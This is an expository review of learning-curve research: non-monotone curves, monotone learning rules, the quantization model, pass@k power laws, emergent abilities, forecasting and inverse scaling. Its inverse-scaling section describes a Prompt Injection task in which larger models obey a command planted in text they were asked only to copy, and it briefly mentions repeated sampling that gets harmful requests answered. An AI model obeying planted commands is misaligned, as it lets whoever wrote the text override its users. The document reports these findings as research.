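The overall rate of non-monotone and ill-behaved curves depends heavily on which methods the database includes. Yan and colleagues write that they excluded quadratic discriminant analysis because some of its curves weren't reproducible, but their overall figures match the average over 23 methods only if that method is included. Without it, the average across methods is about 9.6% for non-monotone curves and 12.6% for ill-behaved ones.

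Linear discriminant analysis is closely related to least squares, and its peaks occur where the number of examples roughly equals the number of inputs, as the theory predicts. The neural network's peaks occur because the software trains on small batches, and at certain sample sizes the last batch contains only one or a few examples, which disrupts training. Standardizing the inputs removed these peaks, although rescaling made little difference for most methods.

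Dipping can be more serious because, in its theoretical form, the error never recovers, no matter how much data is added. Loog and Viering trace it to two conditions that must both hold: no model available to the learner is fully correct, and the learner minimizes something other than the error used to judge it. A finite database can't show whether a rise in error is permanent or would reverse with more data.

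Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout and haven't tested whether tuning would remove the failures. Their results also don't apply directly to language models, which can get worse with further training for other reasons.

### Learners whose expected error never rises

In 1996 Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured that no classification method could be both consistent and monotone on every distribution. *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (Pestov, 2021) disproved this for problems with two labels.

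Pestov's rule divides the input space into cells and predicts the majority label in each cell. With fixed cells, more data never raises the expected error. But a consistent rule has to keep splitting its cells to capture finer detail, and a split can raise the error. Suppose that in one half of the space the label is always 0, and in the other half it is 1 with probability 10%. The best prediction is 0 everywhere, with an error of 5%. A vote among three examples from the whole space has an expected error of 5.65%. If we split the space into its two halves and take a vote among three examples in each, the expected error rises to 6.12%, even with twice as much data. The split doesn't help because the best prediction is the same in both halves, and it makes the wrong label win more often in the noisy half.

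Such losses occur when nearly all the labels in a cell agree. Pestov's rule therefore splits a cell only if a separate batch of test examples contains a large enough share of both labels. The required share shrinks toward zero over time, so the rule eventually splits every cell that should be split. The rule updates its predictions only when it has enough new data to outweigh the risk of a mistaken split. The waits between updates grow so fast that Pestov calls the rule too slow for practical use.

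Other researchers have built wrappers, which make any existing learner more monotone. They keep the current model until one trained on more data does clearly better. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) uses a statistical test on held-out data to decide when to switch. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fewer than 1% of the wrapper's decisions made the model worse. Wrappers may slow learning, according to *The Shape of Learning Curves*.

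*Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) extends the idea to any bounded loss, without held-out data. The wrapper trains a candidate on the first k examples, for each k in turn, and adopts it only if its average loss is lower than the current model's by a margin that covers the statistical uncertainty. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, the risk never rises once the sample exceeds a modest starting size. In the worst case, n examples require n training runs. The excess risk is at most three times that of the original learner, plus a term that shrinks with n.

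Mhammedi proves a slightly weaker result for the expected risk, which may rise by up to 1/t^b at step t, for a chosen b ≥ 1. With b = 2, the rise at t = 1,000 is at most one millionth. The paper originally claimed that the expected risk never rises, until Bousquet and collaborators found a mistake in the proof.

Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022), in *Monotone Learning*, explain why the last step is hard. If the candidate is worse than the current model, any chance of adopting it by mistake raises the expected error, and no test on finite data can reduce that chance to zero without also rejecting every good candidate. They solve this by deliberately making the output slightly worse and reducing this handicap as the data grow. The improvement from the smaller handicap offsets the expected harm from an occasional bad switch.

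With two labels, the wrapper works as follows:

1. It divides the data into blocks, each four times as large as the one before, and trains a candidate on the earlier blocks.
2. It compares the candidate with the current model on a fresh block, and switches only if the candidate wins by a clear margin.
3. On a final block, it chooses between the selected model and its exact opposite, whichever makes fewer errors. This keeps the expected error at or below 1/2.
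4. With a small probability, it ignores that comparison and picks between the model and its opposite at random.

When the comparison block grows from 65,536 to 262,144 examples, the probability of a random pick falls by 1/1,024, from 1/512 to 1/1,024. The probability of a harmful switch is at most 1/1,024, the same as that reduction. If the current model has an expected error of e after step 3, a harmful switch raises the error by at most 1/2 − e, and each avoided random pick lowers it by 1/2 − e on average. The expected error therefore can't rise for any distribution.

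This guarantee uses up a lot of data. With a million examples, the wrapper trains its last candidate on only 87,381. It uses 262,144 for the comparison and another 262,144 for the final choice, and discards the other 388,331. In general, Bousquet and colleagues guarantee that the wrapper's error is no more than the original learner's error when trained on some amount between about a thirtieth of the data and all of it, plus a term of order √(log n/n). The result holds for any finite number of labels, but only when the loss is the plain error rate.

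Even if a learner's expected error never rises with more data, its error in a single training run can. Suppose that in one fixed cell the label is 1 with probability 10%. Predicting by majority vote has an expected error of 18% with one example and 12.24% with three. But if the first label is 0, there is a 1% chance that the next two are both 1, which flips the prediction and raises that run's error from 10% to 90%. The wrapper of Bousquet and colleagues can also switch to a worse model in a particular run. Mhammedi's guarantee is more relevant to someone who will train only one model, because it covers all the later steps of a single run at once, with a failure probability that the user sets in advance.

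## How do averages over tasks create smooth curves and sudden jumps?

An average over tasks rises smoothly when the tasks improve at different budgets, and it jumps when many of them improve at nearly the same budget. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and models go from failing to solving each task at a particular training budget. If these budgets are spread evenly between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations on a logarithmic axis, each tenfold increase adds 25 points to the score. If 80 of them lie between 10²² and 2 × 10²², doubling the budget there adds 80 points. Each task switches abruptly in both cases, so we can't tell from the shape of the average curve how any single task behaves.

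A test that gives no credit for partial success can also make scores jump, even when nothing in the models changes abruptly. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how many of the jumps in language models' scores arise this way.

### Smooth loss from skills learned one at a time

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, averaged over a large amount of text. As models grow, their loss falls roughly along a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in size multiplies the removable part of the loss by the same factor. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that this smooth curve is an average over many abrupt steps. They make three assumptions:

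- Prediction relies on separate skills or pieces of knowledge ("quanta"), and a model has either learned a given one or not.
- Models learn the most useful skills first.
- The share of predictions that need the i-th skill, p_i, is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), for some α > 0.

In the simplest version, each prediction needs exactly one skill, and the loss is 1 without that skill and 0 with it. The average loss of a model that knows the first n skills is then the combined share of all the others:

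L(n) = p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ... ≈ n^(−α) / (α ζ(1+α)),

where ζ(1+α) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. For α = 0.4, the average loss is about 0.31 after 10 skills, 0.13 after 100 and 0.05 after 1,000. The 101st skill lowers the average by only 0.0005, although the loss on the predictions that need it drops from 1 to 0.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills a model learns then grows in proportion to model size, and the loss falls as a power of model size with exponent α. They also assume that a model learns a skill once it has seen a fixed number of examples of it. Rarer skills need more data, so the exponent for data is smaller, α/(1+α), or about 0.29 for α = 0.4.

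They tested the idea on small networks with 500 artificial subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 100-bit string is odd. With α = 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. A training set of 10,000 examples may therefore not contain the rarest subtask, while one of 5 million contains it nearly 300 times. The average loss followed a power law, but on each subtask the networks failed below a certain amount of data and succeeded above it.

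The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven models of different sizes from the open Pythia family on about 10 million tokens. For the six smaller models, the loss followed a power law with exponent 0.083, so doubling the number of parameters cut it by about 6%, but the largest model did not fit this trend. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, as the theory predicts, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that those tokens depend on several skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can imitate any smooth curve. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

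In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for separate skills within the loss on single tokens. Training moves a model's parameters in many directions at once, and their method estimates how much of each change in loss comes from each direction. They tried it on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the position of the digit in the answer. When they grouped them by the loss curves for individual directions, they also found the skill of carrying a digit. So at least in this small case, the learning of a distinct skill was hidden within a smooth loss curve for a single token.

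### Power laws from repeated attempts

Averaging can also turn exponential curves into a power law. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks by the same factor with each further attempt. But researchers who averaged over whole benchmarks found that failure fell only as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how p varies between tasks.

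Their measure is the negative logarithm of average pass@k, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When failure is rare, this is almost the same as the average failure rate, which is easier to work with. Let p have the density b p^(b−1) between 0 and 1, so that the share of tasks with p below x is x^b. The average failure rate after k attempts is

∫₀¹ b p^(b−1) (1 − p)^k dp.

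For large k, only small values of p contribute much, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp gives k^(−b) times the integral of b u^(b−1) e^(−u), which approaches Γ(b+1), where the gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The result is

average failure rate ≈ Γ(b+1) k^(−b).

For b = 0.5, Γ(1.5) is about 0.886. The table compares this average with a single task that has the same failure rate at one attempt.

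| Attempts | One task with p = 1/3 | Average over tasks, exact | 0.886/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.270 | 0.280 |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁶ | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The average failure rate falls slowly because of the hardest tasks. After 100 attempts, the model has almost certainly solved any task whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 0.01. Tasks with p below 0.01 make up 10% of all tasks but account for about 84% of the remaining failures.

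So 100 times as many attempts cut the average failure rate tenfold, but individual tasks don't follow this rule. Going from 10 to 1,000 attempts reduces the failure rate from 90% to 0.004% on a task with p = 0.01, but only from 99.9% to 90% on a task with p = 0.0001.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues prove that only the density near p = 0 determines how the average failure rate falls. If the density behaves like C p^(b−1) there, the average falls as C Γ(b) k^(−b), and under mild conditions the converse also holds. They checked this on Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law. The theory also explains why one model's failure rate on repeated harmful requests fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so that model had no tail of nearly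 impossible cases.

A real benchmark has finitely many tasks, so the power law can't continue forever. Eventually only the hardest task matters, and the average either falls exponentially or levels off because the model can never solve that task. A fitted power law therefore describes only the measured range of k, and extending it requires an assumption about tasks too hard to measure. For example, if a model has failed a task 1,000 times, p might be 0.0005 or 0.

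Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues propose first estimating the distribution of p, including the share of tasks with no successes so far, and then calculating the curve from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error of the estimated exponent about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the averages.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance over a wide range of training budgets and then rises sharply. The paper's examples come from models now several generations old. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until its training budget reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and another model, LaMDA, did so until about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice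 exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the jumps. On six tasks with such jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer without a mistake.

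Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from the scores. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right independently with probability q. Its score is then q¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Share of answers fully right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
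| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Token accuracy rises by less than a quarter in this table, but the share of correct answers rises more than eightfold. The effect is larger for longer answers. Errors in real answers aren't independent, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge, but the calculation reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

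Small tests make the jump look even sharper. At a token accuracy of 0.60, the model gets 0.6% of ten-token answers right, so it would more likely than not score zero on a 100-question test. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more arithmetic problems for the GPT-3 family and found that even the smaller models scored above chance. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs instead of requiring exact answers, performance improved smoothly with model size.

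They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the jumps that earlier researchers had identified by hand appeared under just two scores: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit when the right option has the highest probability. The researchers in this study could test whether jumps disappeared under a different score only for LaMDA, whose outputs were public. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer.

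A jump that comes from how answers are scored can still matter. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit sum can't use one with only nine correct digits, so for that person the model goes from being useful 11% of the time to 90% of the time. The smoother score is useful because it shows progress before the exact score does.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

Later work found jumps that remain even with a smoother score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tested them on 12 datasets, and compared scores with training loss instead of model size. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam and two sets of mathematics word problems), scores stayed at chance level until the loss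 fell to about 2.2. The turning point was the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability the model gave to the right answer, which is a continuous score. The turning point remained, both with this score and with the Brier score, where lower is better. The Brier score had improved somewhat before the turning point, but that needn't reflect any knowledge of the subject, because a model can halve its expected Brier score just by guessing less confidently. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an expected score of 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75.

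The threshold of 2.2 is specific to this mixture of text and this way of splitting it into tokens. The finding also doesn't explain why the score is flat before the threshold. Wu and Lo (2024) suggest in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancel out, and that the overall score starts to rise when performance on the easy questions stops getting worse. If so, averaging produces the flat stretch and hides changes that would be visible if the easy and hard questions were scored separately.

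### Training runs that split into two groups

Most scaling curves have one training run at each model size, so they can't show how much the results depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models repeatedly with different random seeds, which determine a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size on addition with sequences up to length 35 and tested them at length 40.

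At the smallest size, no run learned to handle the longer sequences. At larger sizes, the runs split into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. As size increased further, the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the mean, but the most common result jumped from low to high. Someone who trained a single model at each size would probably have seen this jump and might have concluded that the ability requires a certain size, even though some smaller models had already learned it.

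When runs split like this, the mean may be far from the score of any actual run. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions. With three layers, most runs scored around 70% on a test that distinguishes the correct grammatical rule from a simpler one. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer runs had succeeded, the two sizes would have had about the same mean, but every six-layer run would have differed from it by at least 30 points. The mean would still be a sensible forecast for a six-layer model that hasn't been trained yet.

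The split persisted in the addition experiment when Zhao and colleagues measured the runs by the largest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously, so it isn't just an effect of scoring. They also found it in language models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained each model further with 80 seeds. MMLU-style questions made up 10% of the training data. The smaller model's runs split into a group near 0% accuracy, which hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and a group at 25% (the level of guessing) or above. All the larger model's runs scored around 25% or above.

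These results partly support both sides of the debate. The jumps in single runs are real, since a run either learns the task or doesn't, but the model size at which a jump occurs depends partly on luck. It's less clear how far this extends to the largest models, because the Qwen runs started from mostly identical parameters and nobody can afford to train a frontier model from scratch 80 times.

### Training on the test task

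The Qwen runs near 0% had failed at the test's format, which suggests that some jumps on MMLU have little to do with its subject matter. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this in 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean practice with the kind of question a test uses, not exposure to leaked questions.

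For the same training budget, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than earlier ones on MMLU and about 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of math word problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the finished models, training each a little further on the same practice data. The differences shrank to about half a point on both tests. The newer models had apparently gained most of their lead from practice with similar questions.

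Practice also changed where the jump occurs. For the older models alone, the researchers estimated the training budget at which MMLU scores begin to rise above chance. They also measured how well a straight line fits the scores when they are plotted against the logarithm of the training budget (R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

| Practice examples | Budget where scores begin to rise (operations) | R² of a straight line |
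|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

With 64,000 examples, the starting point fell by a factor of 23 and most of the apparent jump disappeared, even though the score was still plain accuracy. The practice questions came from other multiple-choice tests, and fine-tuning used very little computation compared with the original training, so the small models are unlikely to have learned 57 subjects from it. More likely, they already had some of the knowledge but couldn't yet express it by choosing a letter. Scores also rose more smoothly when the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer, instead of asking it to pick a letter, but changing to the Brier score didn't remove the jump.

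A small model that scores at chance level on a test may have the ability being tested but lack practice with the format. A modest amount of fine-tuning can then change the result without any increase in model size.

### The debate in 2026

Recent reviews accept part of the 2023 critique. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Others appear in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same time during training. Researchers do not yet know which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in a model's internal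 mechanisms.

Before calling an ability emergent, researchers can at least rule out simpler explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score, separating easy tasks from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that start to change before the score does. The experiments of Zhao and colleagues suggest also repeating training runs with different seeds, at least at sizes where that is affordable.

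### Forecasting single tasks from small budgets

Someone planning a large training run wants to know whether results from small models predict a particular ability, but averages are easier to predict than single tasks. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI forecast its average result on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. But performance on some individual problems got worse as models grew before it improved, or showed no steady trend.

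Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, individually reexamined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had reported that error averaged over tasks follows a simple curve as the loss falls. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to tell, or improved suddenly.

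The 39% figure depends on the models and tasks used, and a task that is predictable in one laboratory may not be in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found clear differences on three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores changed direction as the loss fell, while the other's improved smoothly. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

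Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report much better forecasts. They trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they model accuracy Q at training budget C as

−log Q = A / C^a,

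with separate constants A and a for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. If a is 0.3, for example, a tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, so an accuracy of 0.06 rises to 0.25, then to 0.50, 0.71 and 0.84. The formula thus produces an S-shaped curve without any sudden change.

They fitted the constants on budgets up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted results for budgets up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, with benchmarks ranging from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K. A more flexible formula that allows one bend in the curve had a slightly larger average error, 2.5 points. But each formula was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks, so the one with the lower average error isn't necessarily the better choice for a particular task.

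The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used fewer and better-known benchmarks, trained all their models in a consistent way, and extrapolated by less than a factor of seven. They also fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can predict how an ability will improve once it is visible, but it wasn't designed to predict when an ability will first appear.

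Poor tuning may make small experiments look less informative than they are. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. They could see no scaling law for the loss when they tried four combinations of settings per model size, but they could see one with 64 combinations and estimate it accurately with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Even with good tuning, small errors in the fit grow when researchers extend it to much larger models.

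An accurate forecast of the loss is also not enough to predict ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues assume, based on earlier experiments, that models with the same loss on the same training data have the same abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments in which models with nearly the same loss differed substantially on tasks. Even if the assumption is correct, forecasters still need to know which loss corresponds to which score. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, someone who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had only chance-level MMLU scores to extrapolate from.

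Two proposals aim to find a trend below such a threshold. Wu and Lo fit separate curves to easy and hard questions and combine them to predict where the total score will start to rise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest fine-tuning every small model on the task first, so that its score rises above chance and a trend becomes visible. The resulting trend can be used to predict how larger models will score after the same fine-tuning, which may be what a safety evaluator wants to know, but not how they will score without it.

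## When does more training make a model worse?

A language model can get worse at a task with more training even while its loss keeps falling. This can happen when learning to predict text also strengthens a tendency that produces wrong answers on that task, or when very long training leaves the model easier to damage in later fine-tuning. Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance falls as the training budget grows, at least over some range. Most of the evidence comes from comparing separately trained models of different sizes, though some comes from following single models through training.

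### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, an argument for the task's importance, and results from GPT-3 models. The organizers then tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to exclude any that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer samples of the questions, because marking wrong answers as right could make larger models appear to do worse. On the winning tasks, these people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

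The contest drew 99 entries, of which 11 won third prizes. The organizers gave no second or grand prize, in large part because the entries didn't show convincingly that the failures would matter in real use. Entrants were looking for failures, so 11 out of 99 isn't an estimate of how often performance on ordinary tasks gets worse with scale.

The contest's models had between 1.6 million and 280 billion parameters and used between about 4 × 10¹⁸ and 5 × 10²³ training operations. They included GPT-2, GPT-3, Meta's OPT, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and unreleased Anthropic models. Some had only learned to predict text, while others had further training to follow instructions. McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for the failures:

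- Strong prior: larger models rely more on memorized text, even when the prompt contradicts it.
- Unwanted imitation: the training text contains human mistakes, and larger models are better at reproducing them.
- Distractor task: the real task resembles an easier one, which models learn to do first.
- Misleading examples: the solved examples in the prompt are correct, but they also fit a wrong rule.

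Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the winning tasks in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table gives PaLM's accuracy in percent at four sizes, except for Prompt Injection, where it gives loss, so lower is better.

| Task | What the model must do | Proposed cause | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
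|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | Strong prior | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous saying a different ending | Strong prior | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning, such as π = 462 | Strong prior | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | Copy a sentence without obeying a command in it | Strong prior | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
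| Modus Tollens | Recognize a valid deduction | Unwanted imitation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Distractor task | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | Distractor task | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Distractor task | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds new information | Distractor task | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
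| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Misleading examples | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after repetitive examples | Misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |

### Judging a bet by its outcome

In one Hindsight Neglect question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He takes the bet and wins. The model is then asked whether he made the right decision. The correct answer is no, because the bet's expected value is −$46.70.

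The prompt begins with ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The examples fit two rules equally well, judging a bet by its expected value or judging it by its outcome. The two rules give opposite answers on every test question. A model that can't apply either rule guesses and scores about 50%. A model that judges by outcome scores near 0%, and one that judges by expected value scores near 100%.

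PaLM's scores fit this account. The smallest model scored close to chance. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 20%, as it would if, for instance, it went by the outcome on 60% of the questions and guessed on the rest. The largest model answered most questions correctly. Wei, Kim and colleagues offer this account as a hypothesis and didn't test the mechanism directly.

The mean over the four sizes is 50%, the same as guessing, even though one model did far worse and another far better.

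### Trends that reversed

Wei, Kim and colleagues classify six of the eleven tasks as U-shaped, meaning that performance fell and then recovered. Four remained inverse, and Repetitive Algebra improved at every step. So for most of the tasks, extending the downward trend to the largest PaLM model would have predicted the wrong direction.

On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest model still did worse than the smallest, so "U-shaped" doesn't mean a task was solved. The boundary between the classes is also loose. The loss on Prompt Injection fell from 2.2 to 1.7 at the last step, yet the task still counts as inverse.

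The average over the ten tasks scored by accuracy went from 52.7% for the smallest model to 36.5%, 40.3% and finally 55.9% for the largest. The largest model did worse than the smallest on seven of the ten tasks, but large gains on the other three raised its average. Modus Tollens also distorts the comparison, because every correct answer in it is "yes" and the smallest model's perfect score may only show a tendency to say yes.

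Compute alone doesn't determine where a trend turns. On Hindsight Neglect, PaLM had begun to recover by 62 billion parameters, with about 2.9 × 10²³ training operations, but the DeepMind models showed strong inverse scaling even though the largest used nearly twice as much compute. The prompt also matters. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one randomly chosen solved example to each question, the trends on all four inverse scaling tasks became U-shaped or flat. The largest model scored 24.4% on Pattern Match Suppression with random examples, but only 0.2% when every question had the same example. Adding an example with step-by-step reasoning raised the largest model's NeQA score to 89%, and larger models mostly did better than smaller ones.

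On some tasks, loss fell with more training and then rose. In the Prompt Injection task, a model must copy or capitalize a sentence without obeying a command planted in it. Small models couldn't reliably copy or capitalize the sentence, but their loss fell until training reached about 10²¹ operations. Beyond that, models became better at following instructions, including the planted command, and loss rose in every model family. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to persist unless developers trained models to distinguish instructions from other text.

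Reversals also occurred within single training runs. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's models at 15 points during training, up to 400 billion tokens. On Memo Trap and Redefine, the large models first improved and then got worse. On Resisting Correction, the largest model switched between improving and getting worse several times.

The newest model in either paper is GPT-4, from 2023. It did very well on Hindsight Neglect, Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. If the distractor explanation is right, the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026 should do well on most of the distractor tasks, but these results don't test that. Results on the strong-prior tasks are harder to predict, because more training strengthens both a model's recall of memorized text and its ability to follow the prompt. *Inverse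 Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) examines a related question, whether letting a finished model reason for longer can make its answers worse.

### Truthfulness

Truthfulness matters for safety, and its trend with scale changed direction. TruthfulQA, a test from 2022, asks questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. In its original evaluation, larger models gave fewer correct answers. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to unwanted imitation, because a model that predicts human text well also predicts popular falsehoods well.

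Wei, Kim and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA scores in BIG-Bench followed a U-shape, falling and then rising as models grew. McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, reversed the tendency of larger models to repeat misconceptions more often. But they also cite a finding that RLHF introduced other biases that grew with model size, such as favoring liberal answers to political questions. A decline in one trait as models grow is therefore weak evidence about the next generation if developers also change the training method.

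A trait can also worsen in relative terms while the overall score improves. Larger versions of Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, wrote more correct code whether or not the prompt contained subtle bugs, but the gap between their results on buggy and clean prompts widened as the models grew. An average over both kinds of prompt would show only the improvement.

### Opposite trends within one average

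Numbers make it easier to see how opposite trends on easy and hard questions can cancel out, as Wu and Lo suggest. Suppose that half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and that four models of increasing size score as follows:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

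Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that nothing changed until the fourth model, when an ability emerged. Wu and Lo report this kind of pattern in 56 language models on six multiple-choice tasks. They score each answer by −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the right option, so a perfect score is 0. They then sort the questions by the scores of models below the threshold at which total accuracy begins to rise.

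Scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. On MMLU, the second rise began at around 3 × 10²² operations, close to where total accuracy jumped.

Wu and Lo compare the easy-question curve to double descent and suggest that distractors explain the hard-question curve. One hard question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, models below the threshold assigned a probability of only 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy". They assigned 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would have been the better answer without the word "doesn't" in the question.

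The sorting could produce part of the pattern, because Wu and Lo sort the questions using some of the same models whose scores they plot. If models knew nothing about a subject, but larger ones were more confident in the same arbitrary answers, the questions on which those answers happened to be right would end up in the easy group. Scores on the two groups would then diverge as models got larger, without any change in knowledge. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would show how much of the pattern comes from the sorting.

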